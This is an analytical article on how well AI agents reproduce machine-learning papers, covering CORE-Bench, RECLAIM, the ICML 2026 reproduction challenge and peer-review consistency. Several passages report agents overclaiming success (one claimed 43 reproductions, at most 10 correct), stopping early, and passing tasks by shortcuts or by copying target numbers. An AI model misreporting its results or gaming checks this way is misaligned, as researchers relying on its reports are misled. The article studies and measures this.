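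Of the 45 tasks, 31 had problems. Fifteen contained errors, such as a wrong reference answer or a missing package. On 20 tasks, including four of those with errors, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the result, so a correct answer didn't show that it had rerun the study. One question asked about the label of a blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. An agent could answer another by counting the rows of a data file that came with the code.

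Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10. The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, 13 of them from computer science. The best agent solved all 39, and the next four each solved 38. Shortcuts therefore can't be the main reason for the high scores. An agent can still pass a task by running only the code it needs for the answer, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the agent reran whole papers.

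High scores could also have come from developers tuning their agents to this set of tasks. To check, Nadgir and colleagues assembled 19 tasks, mostly from other fields: ten from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. They ran 12 agents, all using OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, which scored between 84% and 100% (16 to 19 tasks). This is good evidence that the ability carries over to other fields, but the scores may be slightly too high. The team dropped five tasks after finding errors in them while examining these same agents' failures, and looking at failures is more likely to reveal tasks that were unfairly hard than tasks that were too easy.

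### How much the scaffold matters

Kapoor said the team wasn't sure why Opus 4.5 did so much better with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but offered two guesses. Anthropic might have trained its newer models to work well with its own scaffold, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might help weak models and hinder strong ones. Opus 4.1, an older model, did better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, which fits either guess.

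Nadgir and colleagues later ran three models with three scaffolds each on the corrected tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The last column shows results with Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |

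The models' reasoning settings differ somewhat between columns, and one task is worth 2.6 points, so small gaps mean little. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that CORE-Agent's instructions hold strong models back in general. Opus 4.6, which is newer than Opus 4.5, solved every task with CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 still scores higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but the gap has shrunk from 36 points to eight, or three tasks. Some of the original gap may have come from faulty tasks and grading, or from the limits on each run, and the published results don't separate these causes.

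In the logs, Opus 4.5 read its answer from an image of a figure in 62% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 3% in Claude Code, where it more often took the number from the program's text output. Answers read from a figure after a clean run were right 93% of the time. When agents turned to a figure because they had given up on the code, they were right only about half the time, and Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's shortfall to these cases.

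An overall score can also hide the scaffold's effect. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The scaffold's version matters too. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI than with a later one, in which the agent issued fewer commands and wrote much less.

### Can researchers rely on the agents?

When a researcher uses an agent to check papers, the agent's confidence is, for now, of little use in deciding which results to check by hand. Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex CLI agents five more times each and asked them afterwards how confident they were. The agents succeeded in 93% of the runs, but their average confidence was 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number was unrelated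 to whether the agent eventually succeeded.

The same team tested whether agents save people time. Five of the paper's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers. Ten were award-winning machine learning papers, including five from ACL, a conference on language processing, and only one from ICML. The other ten were social science papers. The person worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI in half of the 50 sessions and without generative AI in the other half. The researchers assigned papers and conditions at random, with some balancing, and set a three-hour limit.

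They estimate that the sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long as those with one, after allowing for differences between papers and between people. This is probably an underestimate, because five of the 25 sessions without an agent reached the time limit, while none of the sessions with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work once the person had started it. The participants found the agent helpful in every session for setting up the software, the step at which most agents had failed in 2024.

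The study is small, and its participants were authors who knew when they had an agent. It also measured speed, and nobody independently checked whether the reproduced results were correct. But it offers a little evidence about the papers that CORE-Bench leaves out, because nobody had confirmed in advance that the machine learning papers would reproduce. At least one attempt matched the published figure for eight of these ten papers. No attempt produced a result for the paper on defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), and for the paper on a language model for Basque, the reproduced figure differed from the published one.

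Eight out of ten is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a rate for the whole field. The team chose only papers with public code, data and weights that looked likely to run in under 45 minutes, and prize-winning papers may be better documented than most. Some targets were also very easy. For example, the MultiWOZ task was to confirm that the dataset's training set contains 8,438 dialogues.

### Between rerunning and rebuilding

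Good agents now have little trouble running released code, at least when the code works. Writing their own is still riskier. In the CORE-Bench v1.1 logs, agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, while agents that abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was the same on the 26 tasks where Nadgir and colleagues saw both approaches, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because agents rewrite code on harder tasks. Several other benchmarks each test a different part of the work between CORE-Bench's tasks and PaperBench's.

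**Setting up a repository.** *SUPER* (Bogin and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to CORE-Bench, but it uses ordinary code repositories that researchers posted with papers on language processing. Some tasks require a number from the paper, and others require the same experiment with a different dataset, model or setting. Human experts first worked out a full solution to each task, so these repositories were also ones that someone had managed to get working. CORE-Bench's builders point out in their 2024 post introducing it, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, that SUPER's tasks all come from AI, while theirs span several sciences. SUPER specifically tests the ability to set up research code that nobody packaged for reuse. It is a poor test of long training runs, because every task has to finish within ten minutes on a machine without a graphics processor.

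**Filling in missing functions.** *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a test made by deleting functions from the code of four papers. A function is a named block of code that does one job, and the deleted ones average 26 lines. The agent receives the remaining code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It passes if it writes the missing functions and all its results are within 5% of those from the original code.

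Kim and colleagues can shift the task gradually from rerunning code towards rebuilding it by deleting more functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tried, passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models passed almost none. The researchers take this drop as a sign that the work gets much harder as it approaches replication from scratch.

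Much of the drop is simple arithmetic, however. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of getting any one function right, and the chances are independent, it will get two right with probability

$$0.365^2 \approx 0.133$$

or about 13%, and five right less than 1% of the time. The observed 9.6% is a bit lower than 13%, so there may be some extra difficulty in writing two functions that have to work together, but most of the fall would happen without it. It also means that agents could improve quickly on this test. An agent with a 90% chance on each function would get all five right 59% of the time.

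AutoExperiment tests only the step from a paper's description to working code, since everything else is provided. When only one function was missing, though, GPT-4o often did fairly well without seeing the paper, presumably because the surrounding code shows what the function has to do. The paper mattered more as more functions were removed. Kim and colleagues also chose papers that other researchers had already replicated and whose code was well documented, so Salunkhe and colleagues' objection to CORE-Bench applies here too.

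*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a wider range of papers, with 28 tasks from 23 papers on language models. It checks the missing function with an LLM judge and with unit tests, which are small programs that compare the function's output with the expected output. This separates writing the code from running the experiment more cleanly than AutoExperiment does. However, passing the unit tests does not show whether the full experiment would give the published result.

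ResearchCodeBench tests whether a model can turn an unfamiliar idea into code. It concentrates on code for a paper's core contribution, the part that is supposed to be new, so a model earns nothing for writing a standard training loop or loading data in a common way. In AutoExperiment, a missing function may be central to the paper or fairly routine, as long as the experiment fails without it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, lists 212 tasks in ResearchCodeBench and a best score of 37.3%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model is from 2025, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

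RExBench, by Edwards, Lee and colleagues, gives the agent a published paper and its code, as CORE-Bench does, but the agent has to carry out an experiment that the paper doesn't contain. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists it as 12 extensions written by experts. The agent can't find the result in the paper or get it just by running the existing code. It has to understand the code well enough to change the right parts and leave the others alone, as much research requires in practice. An expert has already chosen the question, so RExBench tests only whether the agent can adapt someone else's experiment to answer it.

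## What happens when agents face a whole conference's papers as released?

CORE-Bench contains only papers whose code someone had already got working, and PaperBench withholds the authors' code for every paper. Someone who picks a paper from a conference programme may find working code, broken code or none. Salunkhe and colleagues built RECLAIM, released in September 2026, to test agents under those conditions. That summer, Hugging Face had invited anyone with a coding agent to try reproducing the ICML 2026 papers, and volunteers covered about a third of them.

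### Sorting papers by what their authors released

Salunkhe and colleagues started with 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, all of them also on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. An agent built on the language model MiniMax-M2.7 read each paper, picked out its central claim, and tried to open the code, data and trained weights. Anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a request for permission counted as unavailable. The agent fully verified 687 papers, which divide as follows:

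| Group | What the authors released | What is left for the agent to do | Share of the 687 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the finished model | 33% |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | 44% |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | Write the method from the paper | 13% |
| Blocked | Something essential is out of reach | Nothing it can do | 5% |
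| Non-empirical | No experiment to reproduce | Nothing to do | 5% |

Of the verified papers, 77% fell into the two groups with code. Looking for links in abstracts would have given a much lower figure. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one such count, which found a link to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in 19.5% of the papers from three 2024 conferences. But the 77% depends on how accurately an agent sorted the papers, and people checked its decisions only for the pool from which they chose the benchmark.

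RECLAIM has 34 Run papers, 33 Retrain papers and 33 Reimplement papers. Each paper's match target is the cheapest experiment that still supports its main claim, and the number the paper reports for that experiment. Even if a paper highlights its largest model, the agent only has to reproduce the result for a small model if that result supports the same claim. The builders fixed all the targets before any agent ran.

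### Following each number back to a run

RECLAIM's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, is instructed to treat the agent's final report as a set of unproven claims. It searches the logs and saved files for the command that produced each number, and checks that the experiment used the right data and settings. If the logs don't settle a question, the judge can write a program to recompute the result from the agent's saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment.

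Each run gets a whole-number score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more means the agent reproduced the result, and 6 or 7 means it partly reproduced it. An agent that copies the target number from the paper or types it into the code scores zero, however good the rest of its work was.

Three people also split up and graded all the runs that had started, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge agreed with them on which runs had reproduced their target with an F1 of 0.82. The judge confirmed 73 runs, so if the people had confirmed the same number, about 60 runs would be on both lists. This is good enough for comparing groups of papers, but I wouldn't rely on any single verdict. Only one person graded each run, so we don't know how often two people would have disagreed.

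### What four agents managed

Salunkhe and colleagues tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. They used a Claude model for grading but did not test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models because of the cost, so the results are a poor guide to what the best agents of 2026 could do. Each agent attempted each paper only once, so a gap of one or two papers between agents means very little.

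The four agents reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall, succeeding on 14 of the 34 Run papers (41%), 9 of the 33 Retrain papers (27%) and 4 of the 33 Reimplement papers (12%). Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better on Reimplement papers, succeeding on 5 of 33 (15%).

DeepSeek's drop from Run to Reimplement is unlikely to be luck, since chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Its drop from Run to Retrain could easily be luck. The other three agents' success rates differed by at most nine points between Run and Retrain papers, and three of the four agents, including DeepSeek, had a higher average score on Retrain papers than on Run papers. So agents clearly did better when they had the code, but there is little evidence that having the weights helped much.

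That is odd, because training a model should be harder than evaluating a finished one. Part of the explanation may be that when weights are released, agents can measure the wrong artifact. They measured the wrong released artifact in 18 of 136 attempts at Run papers, compared with 9 of 132 at Retrain papers. On Retrain papers, they more often did the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance, which still earns a fairly good score.

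Stronger agents were also much better at setting up a sensible experiment, but only somewhat better at reaching the published number. On Retrain papers, Muse Spark 1.2 got at least part of the way in 23 of 33 attempts, DeepSeek in 22, and MiniMax in 9. Rates of full reproduction on the same papers ranged only from 15% to 27%.

### Why most attempts failed

A language model read the transcripts and labelled each attempt with its main outcome or cause of failure:

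| Outcome or main failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released artifact | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| No label | 28 |
| Couldn't build or install the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
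| Repeated a number that came with the release | 9 |

(One of the 73 confirmed reproductions carries a different label, hence the 72.)

The 76 near misses are hard to interpret. Results vary with the hardware and with the random numbers used in training, and a published figure can also be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have anyone reproduce the papers by hand on the same computers, so they can't separate these causes from mistakes by the agent. But even if every near miss were due to an error in the paper, about 250 other attempts failed for some other reason.

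The most common mistake was rewriting a method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. Of the 63 cases, 38 were on Reimplement papers, where the agent had to write the method, and 25 were on papers with released code. Agents that succeeded at rebuilding a method usually tested the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before spending computing time on it.

Most successful agents ran the authors' main script. The records describe this in 58 of the 73 successes (79%) and 160 of the 299 labelled failures (54%). Much of that gap exists because Reimplement papers have no such script and agents usually fail on them. Among papers with code, the figures are 58 of 60 successes (97%) and between 77% and 89% of failures. Running the authors' script therefore looks close to necessary for success, but most agents that ran it still failed.

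Some of the problems had causes outside the agents. For seven papers, the released model's documentation or configuration file gives a setting that differs from the one in the paper. Five of MiniMax's eight installation failures on Run papers occurred because software had no prebuilt version for the cluster's type of processor. DeepSeek ran into the same problem and, on one paper, solved it by building the package from source.

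Agents rarely failed for lack of computing time. The average unsuccessful attempt used 29% of its allowance, and even on the papers with the largest allowances, agents left nearly all of the time unused. The early stopping that Starace and colleagues saw in 2025 was evidently still common in these models.

The agents also often misjudged whether they had succeeded. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the judge confirmed only 73. MiniMax claimed 43, at most 10 of which were correct. DeepSeek claimed only 19 although the judge confirmed 27, so it failed to recognise at least eight of its successes.

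### From 100 papers to a conference

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of RECLAIM's 100 papers. But the benchmark over-represents Reimplement papers. Weighting DeepSeek's success rates by the real proportions gives

$$\frac{33 \times 0.41 + 44 \times 0.27 + 13 \times 0.12}{33 + 44 + 13} \approx 0.30$$

or about 30%. The denominator is 90 because the formula leaves out the blocked and non-empirical papers. One could reasonably count the blocked papers as failures, since an outsider can't reproduce them, and the figure would then be 28%. The choice hardly matters next to the sampling error. With only 33 or 34 papers in each group, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20% to 40%.

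Even this isn't the rate at which NeurIPS papers reproduce. DeepSeek had to recover only one result from each paper, one that took fairly little compute, and the benchmark has no papers that need very large experiments or paid models. The proportions come from the 687 papers that the sorting agent could fully verify, and the other 313 may well be messier. More importantly, one failed attempt by one model is weak evidence against a paper, since a better agent would raise the 30% on the same papers.

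### A conference in nineteen days

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge covered far more papers, with much less control over how people tested them. Hugging Face ran it from July 15 to August 2, 2026, with alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for participants' agents, sets the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at the conference. Participants chose a paper, set an agent to work on it, and published a logbook with the code, the output and a page for each claim. The agent had to attempt a reproduction even if the authors had released nothing.

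An LLM judge then used the logbook to classify each claim as verified, falsified, reproduced only at "toy" scale, or unsettled.

In Hugging Face's own post about the challenge, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid counts 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. At least one claim was verified for 51% of these papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested for 23%.

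The standard behind the 51% figure is easy to meet, because a paper needed only one verified claim. There were about three logbooks per paper, and those of the two leading participants averaged more than five claims each, so most papers had many chances. The standard behind the 12% figure is stricter than RECLAIM's in that it requires every claim to be verified and not just one result, but looser in that the participants picked the papers themselves.

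### Cheap papers and easy points

Computing power was scarce for participants. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of credit to each of the first 750. At $2 per H100-hour, the rate Salunkhe and colleagues use in their own accounts, that would buy ten hours for everything a participant wanted to try. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) reports that all 750 places were taken by July 17, two days after the start. Anyone without a budget had good reason to choose papers that were cheap to check.

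The scoring also favored claims that took little compute to test. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a toy-scale reproduction, and nothing otherwise. A claim that took a week of training to test earned no more than one that took a few seconds of arithmetic. Participants could also replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and earn full points, as long as the model wasn't the paper's contribution.

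Tang, who finished first on the leaderboard as ai-sherpa, worked on a lot of theory. Tang's profile lists many reproductions that needed only an ordinary processor, on subjects such as the convergence of the Adam training algorithm and delayed learning in ridge regression, a simple statistical method. Others cover benchmark papers that require running models but not training them. The profile also includes a few papers that were more demanding, and some results that Tang reports as negative or incomplete.

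The runner-up, ProCreations, posted about the result, and another user replied with a reconstruction of the leaderboard from the public records. It is unofficial, but the points add up:

| Participant | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy scale | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 |

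These two people each earned full points on at least 97% of their claims, while nearly half of all the papers in the challenge had no verified claim. They may have been unusually skilled, but nobody keeps up about 19 logbooks a day on papers that need long training runs. Together they covered between 363 and 715 of the 2,226 papers, depending on how much they overlapped, so their choice of papers had a real effect on the overall figures.

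Some points could be earned without running an experiment. In the *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations rejects all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning in language models by recalculating percentages from the paper's own tables and figures. The recalculation took a few seconds and would be worth 12 points. One claim is that accuracy falls by 39.7%, but in the data it falls by 39.7 percentage points, or about 60%. That error is worth correcting, but it doesn't affect whether the experiment would give the same results again. ProCreations' *Reproduction logbook* for a paper on training reasoning models reports five claims verified and one falsified. It relies on the paper's printed figures and the authors' released files, though in RECLAIM a number taken from the paper would have scored zero.

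Others tried to earn toy-scale points with experiments that had almost nothing to do with the paper. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave ten maths problems to a small Claude model and counted the answers as toy-scale support for a claim about memory use on very long texts. For a paper on recommending agents to users, JIghomena used five maths problems and estimated five toy-scale points. These are the participant's own estimates, not the judge's verdicts, so they show what the scoring led people to try but not whether it earned them points.

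The organisers told the judge not to trust a logbook's own conclusions, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that they rechecked every claimed falsification. They also reviewed the leading logbooks by hand before awarding prizes. But most of the logbooks behind the 51% were verified only by the judge, so these precautions protect the statistics less than the prizes.

### When two teams disagree

Abid reports conflicting results from independent teams on 242 papers, or 11% of those attempted. A conflict needs at least two teams, so the rate must be higher among papers that more than one team attempted. The unofficial reconstruction has a similar count of 240 papers, with 405 claims marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, 142 were of claims that someone else had verified.

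One such conflict concerns a paper on balancing the learning rates of a network's layers (the sizes of the steps by which training adjusts them). A corollary in the paper covers values of a quantity $\alpha$ up to and including 2/3. A participant called AceVikings tested values from 0.1 to 0.5 and dismissed a mismatch at 0.66 as slow convergence, and the judge accepted the claim as verified. ProCreations tested $\alpha = 2/3$ at 60 network widths and found that the supposedly best setting was the worst of those nearby, which the judge also accepted.

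Both verdicts were reasonable given the evidence in each logbook. But the judge graded the logbooks, and readers can easily mistake the number of verified claims for the number of true ones. A weak test that finds no problem earns the same two points as a thorough one. RECLAIM partly avoids this problem by setting one number and one tolerance in advance, though it could not have caught the mistake at the endpoint.

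The challenge was better at finding errors than at measuring how common they are. Abid lists several confirmed problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code used a different loss function from its theory, and scores distorted by padding (filler that makes inputs the same length). In other cases, counterexamples appeared only after more steps than a short experiment would run. Some authors confirmed the findings and started on corrections. Some claimed falsifications were themselves wrong, and Abid concludes that people still have to check the agents' assumptions.

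### What released code did for human replicators

Agents may do better with released code just because they are good at running it. A study from before agents could do this work suggests that released code helps people too. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) took 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed new data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the remaining 22.

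Seven of the 22 papers had both code and data available, and the team reproduced six of them at least in part. For the 15 with data only, they managed five. The table sets this beside RECLAIM, combining its Run and Retrain papers because both come with code:

| | With code and data | Without code |
|---|---|---|
| Human replicators | 6 of 7 (86%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 of 67 (34%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
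| All four RECLAIM agents | 60 of 268 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

In every row, the success rate with code is between two and three times the rate without it. The rows can't be compared because the human study used a much more lenient standard. A paper counted as reproduced if none of the experiments the team completed had failed, and as partly reproduced if at least one had succeeded. One paper with code passed although the team completed only one of its ten experiments. The team completed every experiment for three of the 22 papers, none of which had released code.

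The human samples are also very small. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time. The 86% success rate is also high compared with other work. Gundersen and colleagues cite three studies in which researchers could run the released code for only 25%, 26% and 32% of the papers they tried. Gundersen's team was willing to write missing pieces of code, and the most-cited papers of their year may be better than most.

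They also looked at which problems went with failure. Poorly documented code didn't seem to matter much as long as people could read it, but problems with the data did. The reproduction failed in all five cases where the dataset available online didn't match the one in the paper, and in all four where the paper didn't explain how the data had been split for training and testing. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a reader can work out untidy code but not which data was used if the paper never specified it.

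Neither study shows that releasing code causes the higher success rate. Careful researchers may be more likely both to release their code and to report results that hold up, and papers without code may describe methods that are harder to rebuild. Giving agents the same papers with and without the code would test this. Kim and colleagues did so on a small scale with their deleted functions. RECLAIM's Run papers would suit a larger test, since the builders have already set the targets and checked that the code is available.

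## What does peer review let in and keep out?

Every paper in PaperBench, RECLAIM and the ICML 2026 challenge had passed peer review before it became a task. Reviewers were looking for good papers, which aren't necessarily typical of research or even correct.

### What reviewers look for

For 2026, ICML asks reviewers to rate each paper from 1 to 4 on four criteria:

- Soundness: whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims.
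- Presentation: whether the paper is clear and explains how it differs from earlier work.
- Significance: whether the problem matters and other people are likely to build on the work.
- Originality: whether the paper offers something new, which can be a new insight into an existing method.

NeurIPS uses nearly the same list but calls the first two "quality" and "clarity". Both conferences tell reviewers that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results, and ICML lists inadequate reproducibility as a ground for rejection. Reviewers mostly have to judge reproducibility by reading the paper.

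ICML also tells reviewers that a paper can be sound even if its contribution is modest, but soundness alone won't get it accepted. An "accept", the second-highest of the six overall ratings, requires high impact on at least one area of AI or moderate-to-high impact on several. Even a "weak accept" requires a contribution that others are likely to build on.

### Useful work that seldom becomes a paper

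A lot of useful machine learning work would do badly on significance or originality, even if done well. An engineer who spends a month tuning the training settings of one company's model learns something valuable to that company but of little use to anyone else. Keeping old training code working as its libraries change produces no claim for a reviewer to assess. Most data cleaning and infrastructure work would also do badly unless it produces a dataset or technique others can use. The separate NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets presumably gives some data work a better chance.

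Writing up each round of tuning as its own paper wouldn't help get the work through peer review. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, announces measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of submissions with small variations on one theme.

Plain replications are also hard to publish. ICML gives "well-known results" as an example of what deserves its lowest rating, and a successful replication mostly confirms a known result. A replication that overturned an important result might do well, because both conferences count new insights about existing methods as original. All this is inferred from the review criteria, since neither conference names tuning, maintenance or replications in its guidelines.

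Failed attempts face a similar obstacle. NeurIPS now lets authors submit a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, but the result has to be surprising and important, and the analysis has to go deeper than observing that an experiment didn't work. This is reasonable for a conference, since most failed experiments interest nobody else, but it means that the paper's new method probably wins in most replication tasks. An agent can often guess which method won before running the comparison, and it never has to discover that an idea is bad and drop it, which is a large part of research.

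### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently reviewers apply such criteria. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test while in charge of the 2014 conference, and they revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random into two groups and sent about 10% of the submissions to both.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second test, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They again picked 10% of the submissions at random and sent two copies of each to separate committees, each with its own area chair and the usual number of reviewers. The committees didn't know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did, and they replied to both sets of reviews.

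| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Two committees that accepted papers at random would also agree on many of them, because both would reject most of what they saw. If each accepts a share $a$, they disagree on a share

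$$2a(1-a)$$

of the papers. The committees of 2021 accepted 22.7% on average, which gives 35.1%. Their actual disagreement rate of 23.0% was therefore closer to what chance would produce than to zero.

The process is better than that suggests, because many of the papers could reasonably have gone either way. The area chairs had marked which decisions they would be willing to change, and the disagreement falls to 16.0% if we exclude conflicts that such a change would have resolved. The two committees' decisions were also correlated. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 15% when the first rejected it.

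Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the inconsistency in the scores of 2014. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the part that all the paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of this paper. The variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the remaining variation was therefore individual opinion. That isn't very surprising, since reviewers have to judge novelty as well as rigour.

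This randomness does less harm to a benchmark than one might expect. If a coin toss decides between two equally good papers, the benchmark loses one but keeps the same mix of work, as it does when builders draw papers at random. The mix changes when reviewers share a judgment, such as that a plain replication isn't original enough. Cortes and Lawrence similarly warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake, because committees that make the same mistakes every time would always reject the same kind of paper.

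### Spotlights and orals

Starace and colleagues chose PaperBench's papers from the spotlights and orals of ICML 2024. The 2021 experiment gives little reason to expect spotlights and orals to be safer choices than posters. One committee picked 29 papers for spotlights or orals and the other picked 25, and they agreed on only three.

Adding up the decisions that Beygelzimer and colleagues report also shows how often the other committee rejected a paper outright. In this table, each committee's acceptance counts separately:

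| One committee's decision | Number | Other committee accepted | Other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Spotlight | 48 | 22 | 26 (54%) |
| Poster | 347 | 170 | 177 (51%) |

The second committee rejected spotlights about as often as posters. It accepted all six orals, which would be unlikely if orals were no better than posters, but six is a very small sample. ICML 2024 made 5.5% of its accepted papers orals, compared with 2.4% at NeurIPS 2021, so its orals were probably a bit less exceptional.

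Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that highlighting a paper is more subjective than scoring it, because the people who choose also consider whether it will interest a broad audience. This favours some topics over others. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) suggests that reviewers are more generous in some areas than in others. If so, choosing the papers with the highest scores will also favour those areas.

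Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Papers with clear writing and a good balance of figures and text were accepted more often. Among papers with low or borderline scores, so were those whose authors replied to reviews faster and at greater length during the rebuttal period. These are only correlations, and researchers with better papers may simply have better answers. Still, they suggest that accepted papers are easier to follow than the average account of an experiment, and so easier for an agent to work from.

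Restricting a benchmark to spotlight and oral papers probably narrows its topics and style more than it raises the chance that the papers' results are correct. It may still be worthwhile for benchmark builders who want papers of wide interest.

### Has growth made reviewing noisier?

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021, but the level of disagreement was about the same in the two experiments. Submissions have more than doubled since 2021.

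Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates how often two committees would disagree about the same paper at ICLR, where submissions grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025. ICLR has not repeated the NeurIPS experiment on this scale, so Huang fitted a statistical model to the public review scores. The model separates differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper. When Huang used it to simulate two committees for each paper, they disagreed on 20–25% of papers. The rate rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance.

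With the committee size fixed at two reviewers, the rise was a statistically significant 0.62 points a year. But authors increasingly withdraw papers that look likely to fail, which changes the mix of papers left for a decision. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the rise shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer significant.

These estimates are exploratory and probably too low. For papers that authors didn't withdraw, the 2021 NeurIPS experiment found 26.6% disagreement, while Huang's model gives 21.9% with four reviewers, the usual number that year. The estimated trend is more reliable than the level, since an error that is similar every year would mostly cancel out.

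Reviews don't seem to have deteriorated much. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how substantial and specific reviews were, and whether authors could act on them. They found no consistent decline in median review quality at ICLR, NeurIPS or ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing. However, a detailed and helpful review can still miss an error.

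### Do the scores predict anything?

Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations that the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size, so they found no relationship. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) also reports only a weak relationship between scores and citations for accepted papers at several venues.

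Part of the reason may be that accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Rejected papers have a wider range of scores, and Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of them and found a correlation of 0.22 between score and citations, which is weak but unlikely to be chance. They conclude that reviewers could identify poor papers well but not good ones. Even so, one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

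Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, got a similar result at ICML 2023. Among authors with several accepted papers, they compared each author's highest-scored paper with the lowest-scored one. The highest-scored papers averaged 25.6 citations and the lowest-scored 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The authors' own rankings predicted citations better, with an average of 27.4 for the papers they ranked first and 13.8 for those they ranked last. The most-cited paper in the data was a poster with a score of 5 out of 10, so a benchmark restricted to spotlights and orals would have excluded it.

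ICML accepted 15 of the 22 submissions that later had more than 150 citations, well above its usual acceptance rate of just over a quarter. But acceptance brings a paper attention, so it may have caused some of those citations. Citations also measure influence, and a paper can be influential even if its results are wrong.

### Does acceptance show that a result holds?

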